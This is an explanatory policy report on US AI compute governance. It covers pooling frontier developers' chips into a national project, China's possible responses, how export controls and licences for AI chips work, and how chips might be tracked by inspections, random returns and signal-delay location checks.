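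A merger could also save effort. The five developers keep many of their results secret, so they presumably repeat one another's failed experiments, and a single project could stop this. The project could also keep several teams working on different methods, but each team would need its own share of the chips, so the project could not use the whole pool for its largest run.

It is hard to say how much bureaucracy would slow a state-led project. A government could avoid some of it by leaving the work with the companies' own staff, but the Genesis Mission's first new supercomputer still arrived months late. A project that worked at 80 per cent of the companies' pace would keep its advantage for almost four years, according to the break-even calculation with current figures. The case for pooling therefore requires only that the government not be much slower than the companies.

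### What would public money add?

Apollo-scale spending no longer looks extraordinary. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend about $740 billion in 2026, roughly three times the $244 billion a year that Berg and Ho imagined for the government. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* that adding SpaceX, which now includes xAI, brings the total to as much as $828 billion. Some of this money is for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and some is spent outside the United States, where the cloud companies also have data centres.

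The chips are also arriving sooner than Berg and Ho expected. If cumulative world sales reach 50 to 60 million H100e by the end of 2026 and the United States keeps its 72 per cent share, it will have 36 to 43 million, well above the 27 million they projected for a year later. For a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2027, the government could in principle borrow 60 to 75 per cent of the country's AI chips for 100 days instead of buying more, but this would displace most of their users.

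A single company might reach this size without help. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and two more years at that rate would take it to about 28 million H100e by the end of 2027. It might not keep up that pace, since Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that OpenAI's spending on compute is growing threefold a year. OpenAI itself forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts of capacity in 2027, according to Epoch AI. If that means 12 gigawatts, and new chips become 40 per cent more efficient each year, it would have about 22 million H100e. But OpenAI would need much of this to serve customers, whereas Berg and Ho's project would use its whole fleet for one run.

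The government could probably help more with construction than with money. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI. xAI built the first version of Colossus in just over four months, so some delays are avoidable. Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends shortening approval times, changing the queue for grid connections, supporting clean on-site power for data centres waiting to be connected, and encouraging manufacturers to make more of the electrical equipment in short supply. A government could do all of this for every developer at once, without a merger.

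Chip supply would be harder to increase. Epoch AI found that the bottlenecks in 2025 were advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, which come mostly from firms that a US priority order cannot reach. An extra $244 billion of demand could therefore raise prices as well as output. Berg and Ho acknowledge that they left out price effects.

Public money would matter more if private investors pulled back. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX each spent more on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026 than they earned in cash from their operations, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. If they cut back, the government could keep data-centre construction going, but it could not easily sustain the recent rate of growth. Epoch AI calculates that once frontier developers have absorbed the spare chips, fourfold yearly growth would require spending to more than double each year, from perhaps $1 trillion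 in 2027. Doubling that to $2 trillion would take about 6.5 per cent of US GDP, eight times the Apollo programme's share.

### How might China respond?

Supporters of a national project usually want to increase the American lead over China. The formula suggests that pooling would do this if China did nothing, but China could pool its chips too. If the largest Chinese developer has the same share of its country's frontier compute as OpenAI has of America's, and both countries' runs keep growing at the same rate, both countries gain nine months and the lead stays the same. Forethought warns that the lead could shrink if Beijing merged its developers faster or more efficiently than Washington.

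China would start with far fewer chips. Not counting smuggled chips, its companies had about a sixth as much compute at the end of 2025 as the five American developers were using. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has a capacity of about 100,000 H100e, only 7 per cent of that of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI. The Chinese government might still find a merger worthwhile, because a country with few chips has more reason to avoid dividing them among several developers.

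China could also try to hold the United States back. Forethought suggests that it might blockade Taiwan or try harder to steal American models. A larger lead should in theory let the United States move more carefully later, but a government that had merged its companies to beat China might find it politically difficult to slow down. Forethought is very uncertain about the overall effect, though its best guess is that a merger would intensify the race.

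A crisis over Taiwan would also disrupt the project's chip supply. Berg and Ho warn that Nvidia might be unable to deliver the chips in a war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war. A pooled project would keep its installed chips, and therefore its one-off gain, but it would have few new chips to grow with.

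In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a US race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. People who want such a race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons. They also assume that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. If both assumptions hold, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence.

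The United States would then face a dilemma, because China would keep pace if it could steal the project's work, and might attack the data centres or chip plants before the project succeeded if it could not. It would perhaps use cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war small. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid a serious risk of war. China might not realise what was at stake, but then the United States would have no rival to race against. The project might stay secret, but its energy use, supply chains and staff would probably reveal it. Or China might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

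They also argue that a decisive advantage would require AI to improve extremely fast, which is when people are most likely to lose control of it. Like Forethought, they worry about concentrated power at home.

They propose an agreement not to build superintelligence, with checks that both sides comply. They call the choice between racing and holding back a trust dilemma, and illustrate it with scores. If both countries hold back, each scores 10. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. If both race, each scores 1. A country that expects the other to hold back should do the same, since 10 is better than 2, but a country that expects the other to race should race too, since 1 is better than 0. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each country does better by racing whatever the other does.

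With these scores, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will do the same. Cooperation looks this easy because Katzke and Futerman give a low value to winning alone. A government that believed it could control superintelligence, and valued victory at 12 instead of 2, would be in a prisoner's dilemma. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how dangerous superintelligence would be to the country that built it first.

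Katzke and Futerman's argument also applies to private developers. If OpenAI were close to a superintelligence that could defeat China's armed forces, Microsoft's ownership of the chips would hardly reassure Beijing. Pooling compute could still alarm Beijing more, because it would show that the US government meant to win. Katzke and Futerman add that the extreme centralisation needed for tight security would make the project more vulnerable to a single attack.

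### Pooling in the *AI 2027* scenario

*AI 2027* describes how two governments might come to pool their chips, in a story informed by forecasts and about 25 tabletop exercises. Its authors present it as an attempt at prediction rather than a recommendation. They thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI, though their median dates were later.

In the scenario, China moves first and begins to nationalise its AI research in mid-2026. At that point it has about 12 per cent of the world's compute, and its leading company is about six months behind OpenBrain, a fictional American competitor. The government gathers chips and researchers at a nuclear power plant and sends over 80 per cent of new chips there. One group soon has almost half of the country's compute. In early 2027, China also steals one of OpenBrain's models.

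In the *AI 2027* scenario, the White House has a contingency plan by August 2027 to use the Defense Production Act to take data centres from OpenBrain's American competitors and give them to OpenBrain. This would raise OpenBrain's share of world compute from 20 to 50 per cent, while its Chinese competitor has 10 per cent. The scenario then splits into two endings, and the American government merges the leading projects in only one of them, the "slowdown" ending. According to the scenario's summary, the merger gives OpenBrain more resources, and outside researchers are brought in to help make its AI safe.

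Raising OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20 to 50 per cent multiplies its compute by 2.5. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* assumes that the world's AI compute grows 2.25-fold a year, so a company with a steady share would need about 1.1 years to gain as much. In the story, China is only two months behind, so this is a very large advantage.

Pooling would also matter more in the AI 2027 scenario than the formula suggests. By August 2027, OpenBrain's AI systems have made its algorithms improve 25 times as fast as they would with human researchers alone, and a shortage of compute for experiments is holding them back. Extra chips would speed up the research itself as well as allow a larger training run. This is probably the best argument that pooling would gain more than a few months, but it depends on AI doing nearly all of the research.

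China's situation has so far differed from the scenario. At the end of 2025, it had a smaller share of the world's compute than in the scenario, even counting smuggled chips, and its national computing network is still not a single project.

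## How do today's export controls on AI chips work?

Under US export controls, a company needs a licence to sell AI chips above a certain performance level to a buyer in China. It must apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces these rules. As of 9 December 2026, BIS considers applications for Nvidia's H200 and slower chips case by case and normally refuses applications for anything faster. Congress is close to passing a temporary ban on sales of the faster chips.

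Export controls are much easier for a government to impose than pooling, because the government doesn't have to buy or run any chips. In April 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring Nvidia to get a licence to sell the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia lost $4.5 billion on inventory and orders it could no longer use. The government paid Nvidia nothing, but it would have owed the chips' market value if it had seized them.

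### From a list to a licence

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department list sensitive goods, require licences for them and act against anyone who sells them without one. The maximum sentence for violating the Act is 20 years in prison, compared with one year for refusing a rated order under the Defense Production Act.

Suppose Nvidia wants to sell 10,000 chips to a cloud company in Shenzhen. It first checks whether the chip is on the US Commerce Department's control list. Advanced AI chips fall under entry 3A090, which covers only chips above certain performance levels. Nvidia then checks the destination, since a chip that needs a licence for China may not need one for Britain. The buyer and the purpose also matter. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a blacklist of companies, called the Entity List, and also considers where a buyer has its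 headquarters. A Chinese company therefore cannot avoid the rules just by having the chips delivered to a subsidiary in Dubai.

If the sale needs a licence, BIS consults the defence, state and energy departments before deciding. Its rules set a review policy for each type of application. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse the licence unless there is an unusually good reason to approve it, while under case-by-case review they weigh the details of the sale. BIS can therefore open or close a market by changing its review policy, without changing the list of controlled chips.

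The foreign direct product rule extends US export licensing to chips made abroad if they are direct products of certain American technology or software, or if they come from a plant that relies on American equipment. Every leading chip plant uses machines from US firms such as Applied Materials and Lam Research, so TSMC needs a US licence to send a controlled AI chip from Taiwan to China. US law can block such sales, but it cannot make TSMC produce more chips.

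A Chinese designer might still order AI chips from TSMC by pretending they are for something else. Since January 2025, BIS has required chip plants to presume that an advanced processor is a controlled AI chip unless its designer has official approval or good evidence shows otherwise. In November 2026, BIS narrowed the ways to overcome that presumption, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

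### How fast is too fast?

The main performance test uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP). It multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on:

TPP = speed × bit length

The H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. It is half as fast on 16-bit numbers, which gives almost the same result. Multiplying by bit length stops a manufacturer from getting a lower score by quoting the speed for longer numbers. If the results for different bit lengths differ, the highest one counts.

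A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under the strictest part of the entry. The H100 has more than three times that TPP, and so does the H200, which has the same processor with more and faster memory. The H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 2,368, about half the threshold.

| Chip | 8-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | TPP | Memory speed (GB a second) | Sales to China, December 2026 |
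|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Below the threshold, but BIS has required a licence since April 2025 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Case by case |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 20,920 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 4,500 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Normally refused |

TPP is a better guide to training than to inference. To write each word or part of a word, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, and this often takes longer than the arithmetic. A model with 70 billion weights, at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes. An H20 can read these weights 57 times a second and an H100 48 times. When serving a single user, the H20 could therefore write about a fifth faster than the H100, although its TPP is 85 per cent lower. The H100 is much better at serving many users at once, because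 it can do calculations for more of them each time it reads the weights.

### Four years of changing rules

The first controls on AI chips, in October 2022, required a licence to export a chip to China if its total processing performance (TPP) was at least 4,800 and it could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips. Nvidia's A100, then the usual chip for training, just met both thresholds. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 for China with slower connections to other chips. The H800 had the same TPP as the H100, so Chinese companies could legally buy almost all of the computing speed that the rule was meant to deny them.

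BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the connection test. It also added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. This stops buyers from getting around the limit by combining many small, fast chips. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 now falls under the strictest controls if its density is 5.92 or more. The H100, at 814 square millimetres, has a density of about 19, while the H20, which Nvidia designed to meet the new rules, has a density of about 3. The same update required licences for exports to dozens more countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, because officials feared that chips would reach China through them.

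In its last week, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued a far more ambitious rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It divided the world into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies could buy chips freely, China and other countries under US arms embargoes could buy almost none, and all other countries had a limit. For most countries in the last group, the basic limit was a total TPP of 790 million through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. Companies could apply for extra capacity on special terms. An American cloud company that did so had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one country with a limit.

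These terms would have taken export control a long way towards directing compute, because they would have governed where Microsoft or Amazon put chips that they owned and used themselves. The rule never took full effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule, which it called bureaucratic and bad for relations with friendly countries.

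The administration reversed its policy on the H20 even faster. In April 2025 it told Nvidia by letter that the chip needed a licence, because its fast memory and connections could make it useful in a Chinese supercomputer. In July it promised to grant licences, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from licensed chip sales to China. By then Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the H20.

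BIS can respond within weeks to a new chip or a new way around its rules because the 2018 Act exempts those rules from the usual requirements to publish a draft and invite comments. But a company planning a data centre over several years cannot rely on the rules staying the same, and neither can anyone who wants the controls to slow China down.

### Licences for the H200

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China and AMD could sell its MI325X, in exchange for a 25 per cent fee, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government collects the fee as an import tariff when the chips enter the United States on their way from Taiwan to China.

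The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, sets the conditions. The chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The memory limit addresses the weakness that the H20 exposed. The MI325X falls just below the TPP limit, and Blackwell chips such as the B200 exceed both limits.

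The sale must also be an export from the United States to a user in China or Macau. Sales directly from Taiwan still face a presumption of denial, as do sales to Chinese companies' data centres in other countries. An independent American laboratory has to test a sample from each shipment to confirm that the chips are no faster than the seller claimed. The test makes it harder to pass off a Blackwell chip as an H200, but it doesn't show where the chips go afterwards.

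A manufacturer's sales of each product to China may not exceed half of what it has sold for use in the United States since the product's launch. If American customers have bought a million H200s, Nvidia can sell up to 500,000 to China, so China can get at most a third of the two countries' combined total. The cap also rules out another chip like the H20, because a product with no US sales has a limit of zero.

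The remaining conditions concern the buyer. The seller must certify that the chips are not for military use and describe how the buyer will keep them physically secure. If the buyer is a cloud company, the seller must list any intended remote customers from China, Russia and six other countries. It must also verify that the buyer will not pass on models trained on the chips to users not named in the application. Much of this information comes from the Chinese buyer, and BIS would struggle to check it inside a Chinese data centre.

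Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, argued in the bureau's announcement of the rule that controlled sales would strengthen American technology. The usual reasoning is that Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia's chips will keep using its software, and that Huawei will have fewer customers. Critics reply that China will develop its own chips anyway, and that the sales will give it more computing power in the meantime.

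Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies applied to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved about 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, as Reuters reported in Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). All four companies are on a Pentagon list of firms with alleged links to the Chinese military, but being listed does not in itself prevent a company from getting a licence.

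If all 879,000 chips were H200s, they would nearly double the roughly 1 million H100e that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. But the committee's records list the licences as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Kessler told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

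One reason is that China requires its own import licences. It approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, only in August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Each company's American licences are thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but Beijing wants most of those chips to stay outside mainland China. The American rule favours deliveries inside China and presumes that licences for deliveries elsewhere will be refused. A Chinese company that must satisfy both governments may therefore get only a small part of its allowance.

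### American buyers first

The H200 rule also determines who gets scarce chips within the United States. The idea comes from the GAIN AI Act, which the Senate passed in 2025 as part of the annual defence bill. The act would have made chip companies offer their products to American customers before selling them to China or other countries of concern. Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against it with White House support, and Congress removed it from the final bill, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The administration then put the core of the act into the H200 rule, as its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, notes in WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

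Under the H200 rule, an exporter must certify that its sales to China will not delay any existing or future order from an American customer for its advanced chips. It must also certify that making the chips for China will not use factory capacity that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for American users.

Suppose Nvidia can make a million chips of one kind a year, and American customers order 900,000 while Chinese customers order 300,000. Without the rule, Nvidia could fill whichever orders paid best. The rule requires it to fill all the American orders first, which leaves at most 100,000 chips for China. American buyers might also pay less, since they no longer have to outbid Chinese ones. This is a little like giving every American customer a weak priority rating, except that the government does not choose among those customers or have to show that chips are scarce.

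The condition would also matter if the US government started a national project. A very large rated order would make other American buyers wait longer, so Nvidia could no longer certify that its exports caused no delays. Chinese customers would lose their deliveries before the cloud companies lost much of theirs.

However, the test does not mention high-bandwidth memory, which is a bottleneck too. It covers only delays to the exporter's own American customers and the use of chip plants. The memory in 879,000 H200s would be enough for about 645,000 B200s. If Nvidia bought that memory for chips bound for China and left Google short of it for TPUs, Nvidia's own customers might face no delay.

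Giving American buyers priority would not speed up American AI by much. The chips approved for China in those six months equal about 5 per cent of what the world added in that period. If having them all had raised American developers' compute by 5 per cent, the developers would have been about 11 days ahead, assuming their compute grows fivefold a year. Denying China the same number of chips affects it much more, because it has so few.

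### Renting chips abroad

For years Chinese companies could legally rent access to chips that they were not allowed to buy. Export rules cover the movement of goods, software and technology, and a chip in Malaysia does not move when someone uses it remotely from Beijing. ByteDance has reportedly used large amounts of capacity in Malaysian data centres.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed this in November 2026 by requiring a licence for the chips that go into certain data centres, rather than regulating the rental itself. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule applies if a site provides "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the aim is to stop companies from using data centres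 in third countries to get around the existing controls. The rule does not cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia, because no hardware leaves the United States.

The rule also requires licences for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because officials think buyers there might pass them on. It restores earlier licence requirements for three other groups of countries, which BIS defines by national security concerns, missile technology and arms embargoes. Companies headquartered in the United States are mostly exempt in the five newly added countries. Microsoft could still equip a data centre in Malaysia, for example, but the exporter would have to report the shipment, which would help the government track chips.

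The rule took effect on 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) had reported three days earlier that the rule would not take effect for 90 days. The law firm's date is probably more reliable, though some parts of the rule may allow extra time.

The rule will be harder to enforce than a ban on shipments. A data centre can quickly change its customers long after the chips have arrived, and a Chinese developer can rent chips through a company registered elsewhere. BIS therefore has to find out who uses a site as well as who owns it, although the contracts are often secret.

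### The bills of 2026

Three bills would turn some of these policies into law and add new restrictions. The Business Times reported on 9 December that all three are in the House's final version of the annual defence bill, and that Congress was on course to pass it within days. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) had released the negotiated text the day before. The bill still needs votes in both chambers and the president's signature.

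The AI OVERWATCH Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. If the ban began in mid-December 2026, it would last until at least June 2028. An earlier version had a two-year ban, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026).

The version that senators agreed in July would also affect slower chips such as the H200. Before approving a licence, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that the export would not reduce American supply, break existing rules on users and uses, or give unauthorised parties remote access. It could no longer approve exports in bulk without individual licences. BIS already applies most of these conditions, so the bill would mainly change who can relax them. A president can now open the Chinese market to Blackwell chips through a BIS rule that takes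 effect the same day, but during the ban he would need a new law.

The MATCH Act would push American allies to restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China, which already cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines but can get some older types. The United States has some influence over ASML because the company makes an essential part of its most advanced machines, the light source, in San Diego. Dutch and Japanese firms would lose sales, and their governments may resent a US law that limits whom these firms can supply. But controls on machines could have a more lasting effect than controls on chips, because China could use each machine to make chips for many years.

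The Chip Security Act would require companies to track the AI chips they export. The technology industry opposes all three bills, but the bills gained support after senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in early December about how the company's chips had reached China. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed them for the first time that week, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

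### Can BIS keep up?

BIS is a small agency for the amount of trade it oversees. It had fewer than 600 staff and a budget of $191 million in 2024, and Congress gave it about $235 million for 2026. Besides AI chips, it controls thousands of products, from machine tools to aircraft parts. In 2024 it had only about a dozen export control officers abroad, whose job includes visiting buyers to check that goods are where they should be.

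At $30,000 each, the 879,000 chips approved for China would be worth about $26 billion, more than 100 times BIS's yearly budget. The government's 25 per cent share, about $6.6 billion, would not go to BIS, but it gives the administration a financial reason to approve sales that BIS is supposed to judge on security grounds.

When it wrote the H200 rule, BIS expected only about 100 extra licence applications a year. But a single application can cover tens of thousands of chips, and a careful official would have to check the American supply, the buyer's security and its remote customers. In The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, three people with knowledge of the matter said that Kessler had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. Because the system's strictness depends on the officials who run it, the same conditions could produce very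 different numbers of approvals under a different head of BIS.

BIS acknowledged that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote its most recent rule, the November controls on rented chips, and told BIS to issue it. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS must still process the licences, in five more countries and for data centres whose customers it has never had to investigate.

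## How does chip tracking work, and how far can it be relied on?

Chip tracking can show fairly reliably that a working chip is outside China, as long as its owner lets it respond to location checks. It is much worse at finding a chip that has gone missing, and it reveals little about who is using a chip or for what. Most tracking today consists of sales records, questions to customers and occasional visits. The most promising addition is verifying a chip's location by timing its reply to a message.

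Export controls depend on chip tracking because a licence sets where a chip may go but does not stop it from being moved elsewhere. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) compares ten kinds of check that the US government could introduce within about a year. The table gives the paper's ratings for six of them.

| Method | What it can show | Main weakness | Rated effectiveness |
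|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping records | Who should have received the chips | Forgery and resale | Low |
| Customer checks | Whether a buyer has links to a forbidden company | They end at the sale | Medium |
| Site visits | Whether the chips are there that day | High cost, staged equipment | High |
| Live video | The same, without the travel | Faked pictures | Medium |
| Random returns | Whether an owner can produce a chip within a day or two | They need a register of owners | High |
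| Signal delay | Whether a running chip is near a known server | No view of chips that are switched off | High |

These ratings are two researchers' judgements, made when nobody had yet used random returns or signal delay to enforce export controls.

### Records and customer checks

Some buyers get their chips directly from Nvidia, while others buy servers from a manufacturer such as Dell or Super Micro, or from a reseller supplied by a distributor. To check a shipment, an auditor picks some chips and compares the licence, invoice, customs filing, transport documents and warehouse records. If 1,000 chips left Taiwan and the warehouse in Malaysia recorded 800, somebody has to account for the other 200.

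Chips become harder to trace with each resale. There are only a few large distributors, but many small resellers spread across many countries. Grunewald told Transformer, a publication about AI policy, that smugglers usually import chips legally into a country such as Malaysia through a distributor or shell company, then relabel them and ship them to China. The shell company disappears, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The last genuine document may therefore record a lawful delivery.

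Nvidia is not liable for what a reseller does with its chips unless it has "knowledge" that the reseller plans to divert them. But it may not avoid finding out. BIS expects a seller to ask about warning signs, such as an order that does not fit the buyer's stated needs. Foreign resellers are liable too, but US prosecutors can put on trial only those they can arrest or extradite.

Better customer checks would search company filings for hidden Chinese owners. This can stop a bad sale, but it does not track the chips afterwards. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, written evidence to the Senate Banking Committee, Huang (2026) said he had not believed that the customer Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. Recent press reports have raised that possibility, and Nvidia is still investigating. A seller can be sincere and still be wrong about a customer, so someone also needs to check the chips.

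### Inspections

An inspector visits the data centre and compares a sample of serial numbers with a list. BIS often lacks a good list, because it knows how many chips a buyer has received but not how many should be on site now. Its record-keeping rules do not generally require inventories, though data centres with advance approval to receive chips must keep them and report twice a year.

BIS also has few people to send. The administration has asked Congress for $450 million for the bureau in 2027, almost double its 2026 budget, but Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even this would be enough. They suggest accrediting private auditors, but no system for doing so exists yet.

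Smugglers can also stage what an inspector sees during a visit. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro, including an executive, with conspiring to smuggle servers to China. According to the indictment, the real machines were already gone, so the smugglers put out non-working replicas with copied labels and serial-number stickers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm during the inspection. An inspector can guard against this by checking that the machines run and verifying the chips' identities electronically.

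Video inspections are cheaper, but AI can now generate a convincing fake of a server room. An auditor can make faking harder by giving staff unexpected instructions, such as to open a particular rack or hold up a code. Even a perfect inspection covers only the sites the inspector knows about. In the 1980s, international nuclear inspectors concentrated on the facilities Iraq had declared and missed a secret weapons programme.

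Random returns reverse the burden. BIS would choose chips by serial number and give their owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby US embassy or consulate. If a share f of the owner's chips is missing, the chance that n random requests find at least one missing chip is about:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Asking companies to return randomly chosen chips is much better at catching large diversions than small ones. Suppose a company should have 2,000 chips but has sent half of them to China. Requesting five chips at random would expose it 97 per cent of the time. If only 100 chips were missing, 20 requests would expose it 64 per cent of the time, and it would take about 60 to reach 95 per cent.

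Avellar and Grunewald expect little disruption because data centres already replace faulty chips. In one fleet of 1,056 Nvidia chips, operators replaced about 0.45 per cent a year, equivalent to nine chips a year in a data centre with 2,000. That routine could easily absorb five requests a year but not sixty, although BIS could lend the owner replacements.

### What a chip can prove about itself

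A chip could in theory find its own position by GPS and report it, but satellite signals rarely get through the walls and metal of a data centre, and they are easy to fake. An internet address gives a rough location but is also easy to disguise. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from IAPS, the think tank where Grunewald works, concludes that such methods are good enough only when chip owners are very worried about being caught.

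A chip's identity is easier to prove. Advanced AI chips contain a secret key, a long number that should never leave the chip. In a process called attestation, the chip uses this key to sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature came from that chip. A replica labelled as the real chip would fail this check because it doesn't have the key.

To locate a chip, a verifier has to time its reply, because attestation does not reveal where the chip is. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for a different tracking system, points out that Nvidia's attestation service can confirm the state of a chip's firmware, its built-in software, but not the chip's location.

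### Timing the reply

The delay method needs a trusted server, called a landmark, at a known location. The landmark sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its secret key and returns. The landmark then checks the signature to confirm that the right chip replied. Because the number is new each time, nobody can answer with a recording of an earlier reply.

The landmark also measures the time between sending the challenge and receiving the answer. No signal travels faster than light, and this one had to go there and back, so:

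distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a landmark in Singapore gets a chip's reply within 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 × 4 ÷ 2 = 600 kilometres away, since the signal travels both ways. A reply from the Chinese island of Hainan, about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 13 milliseconds, so the chip can't be there or on the Chinese mainland, which is farther away.

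In practice, messages mostly travel through glass fibre, where light moves at about two-thirds of that speed. A regulator who assumed fibre would draw a smaller circle and conclude that the chip was within 400 kilometres, but a smuggler with a faster connection, such as a radio link, might be able to keep the chip outside that circle undetected. A circle based on the speed of light in a vacuum avoids this problem because no signal can travel faster.

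Under the stricter limit, many chips that are where they should be fail the test, because internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues. IAPS describes a message from Moscow to New York that went through Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki and covered 11,050 kilometres, although the cities are about 7,500 kilometres apart. Each extra millisecond of delay, whether from a queue or from the chip's signing, adds 150 kilometres to the limit. In moderate testing with real network data, IAPS found that chips might fail to prove they were close enough more than half the time.

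A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow one proves very little. If a chip reported to be in Malaysia takes 15 milliseconds to reply to a landmark server in Singapore, it could be in Hainan, or it could be in Malaysia with a bad connection. The regulator can repeat the test, use a closer landmark or send an inspector.

More landmarks narrow down the chip's location, because it must be inside every circle at once. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adds that a verifier can use past measurements to estimate the most likely position within that area. The estimate helps near borders. Hanoi, for example, is about 140 kilometres from China, so a chip there would have to respond to a landmark in the same city in under a millisecond for the strict limit alone to rule out China.

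IAPS puts the method's accuracy at about 10 to 1,000 kilometres, depending on the technique and the landmarks, and cites one technique with a median error below 10 kilometres where coverage was excellent. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the best accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres), according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Either level of accuracy would be enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to tell two neighbouring data centres apart.

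### How could someone cheat?

An owner can make a chip's position vaguer by delaying its replies, but the delay cannot make the chip look closer than it is. A regulator can treat the location of a chip that replies slowly as unproven. Very fast private lines are a bigger problem, because they can make a distant chip seem nearer in tests that assume ordinary fibre. An attacker who took control of a landmark could also falsify the measurements.

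The signature is another weak point, because somebody with physical access to a chip might extract its key, and the test would then locate the key instead of the chip. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel suggest recognising each chip by tiny differences in how its hardware behaves, which would be harder to copy than a key. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small tests.

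None of this works before a chip is installed and connected, so the delay method cannot detect a diversion between the factory and the data centre. A chip already in China may never respond, and the regulator can learn something from that only if it knows that the chip exists and where it should be. IAPS and Avellar and Grunewald therefore both want a central register of chips, which BIS does not have.

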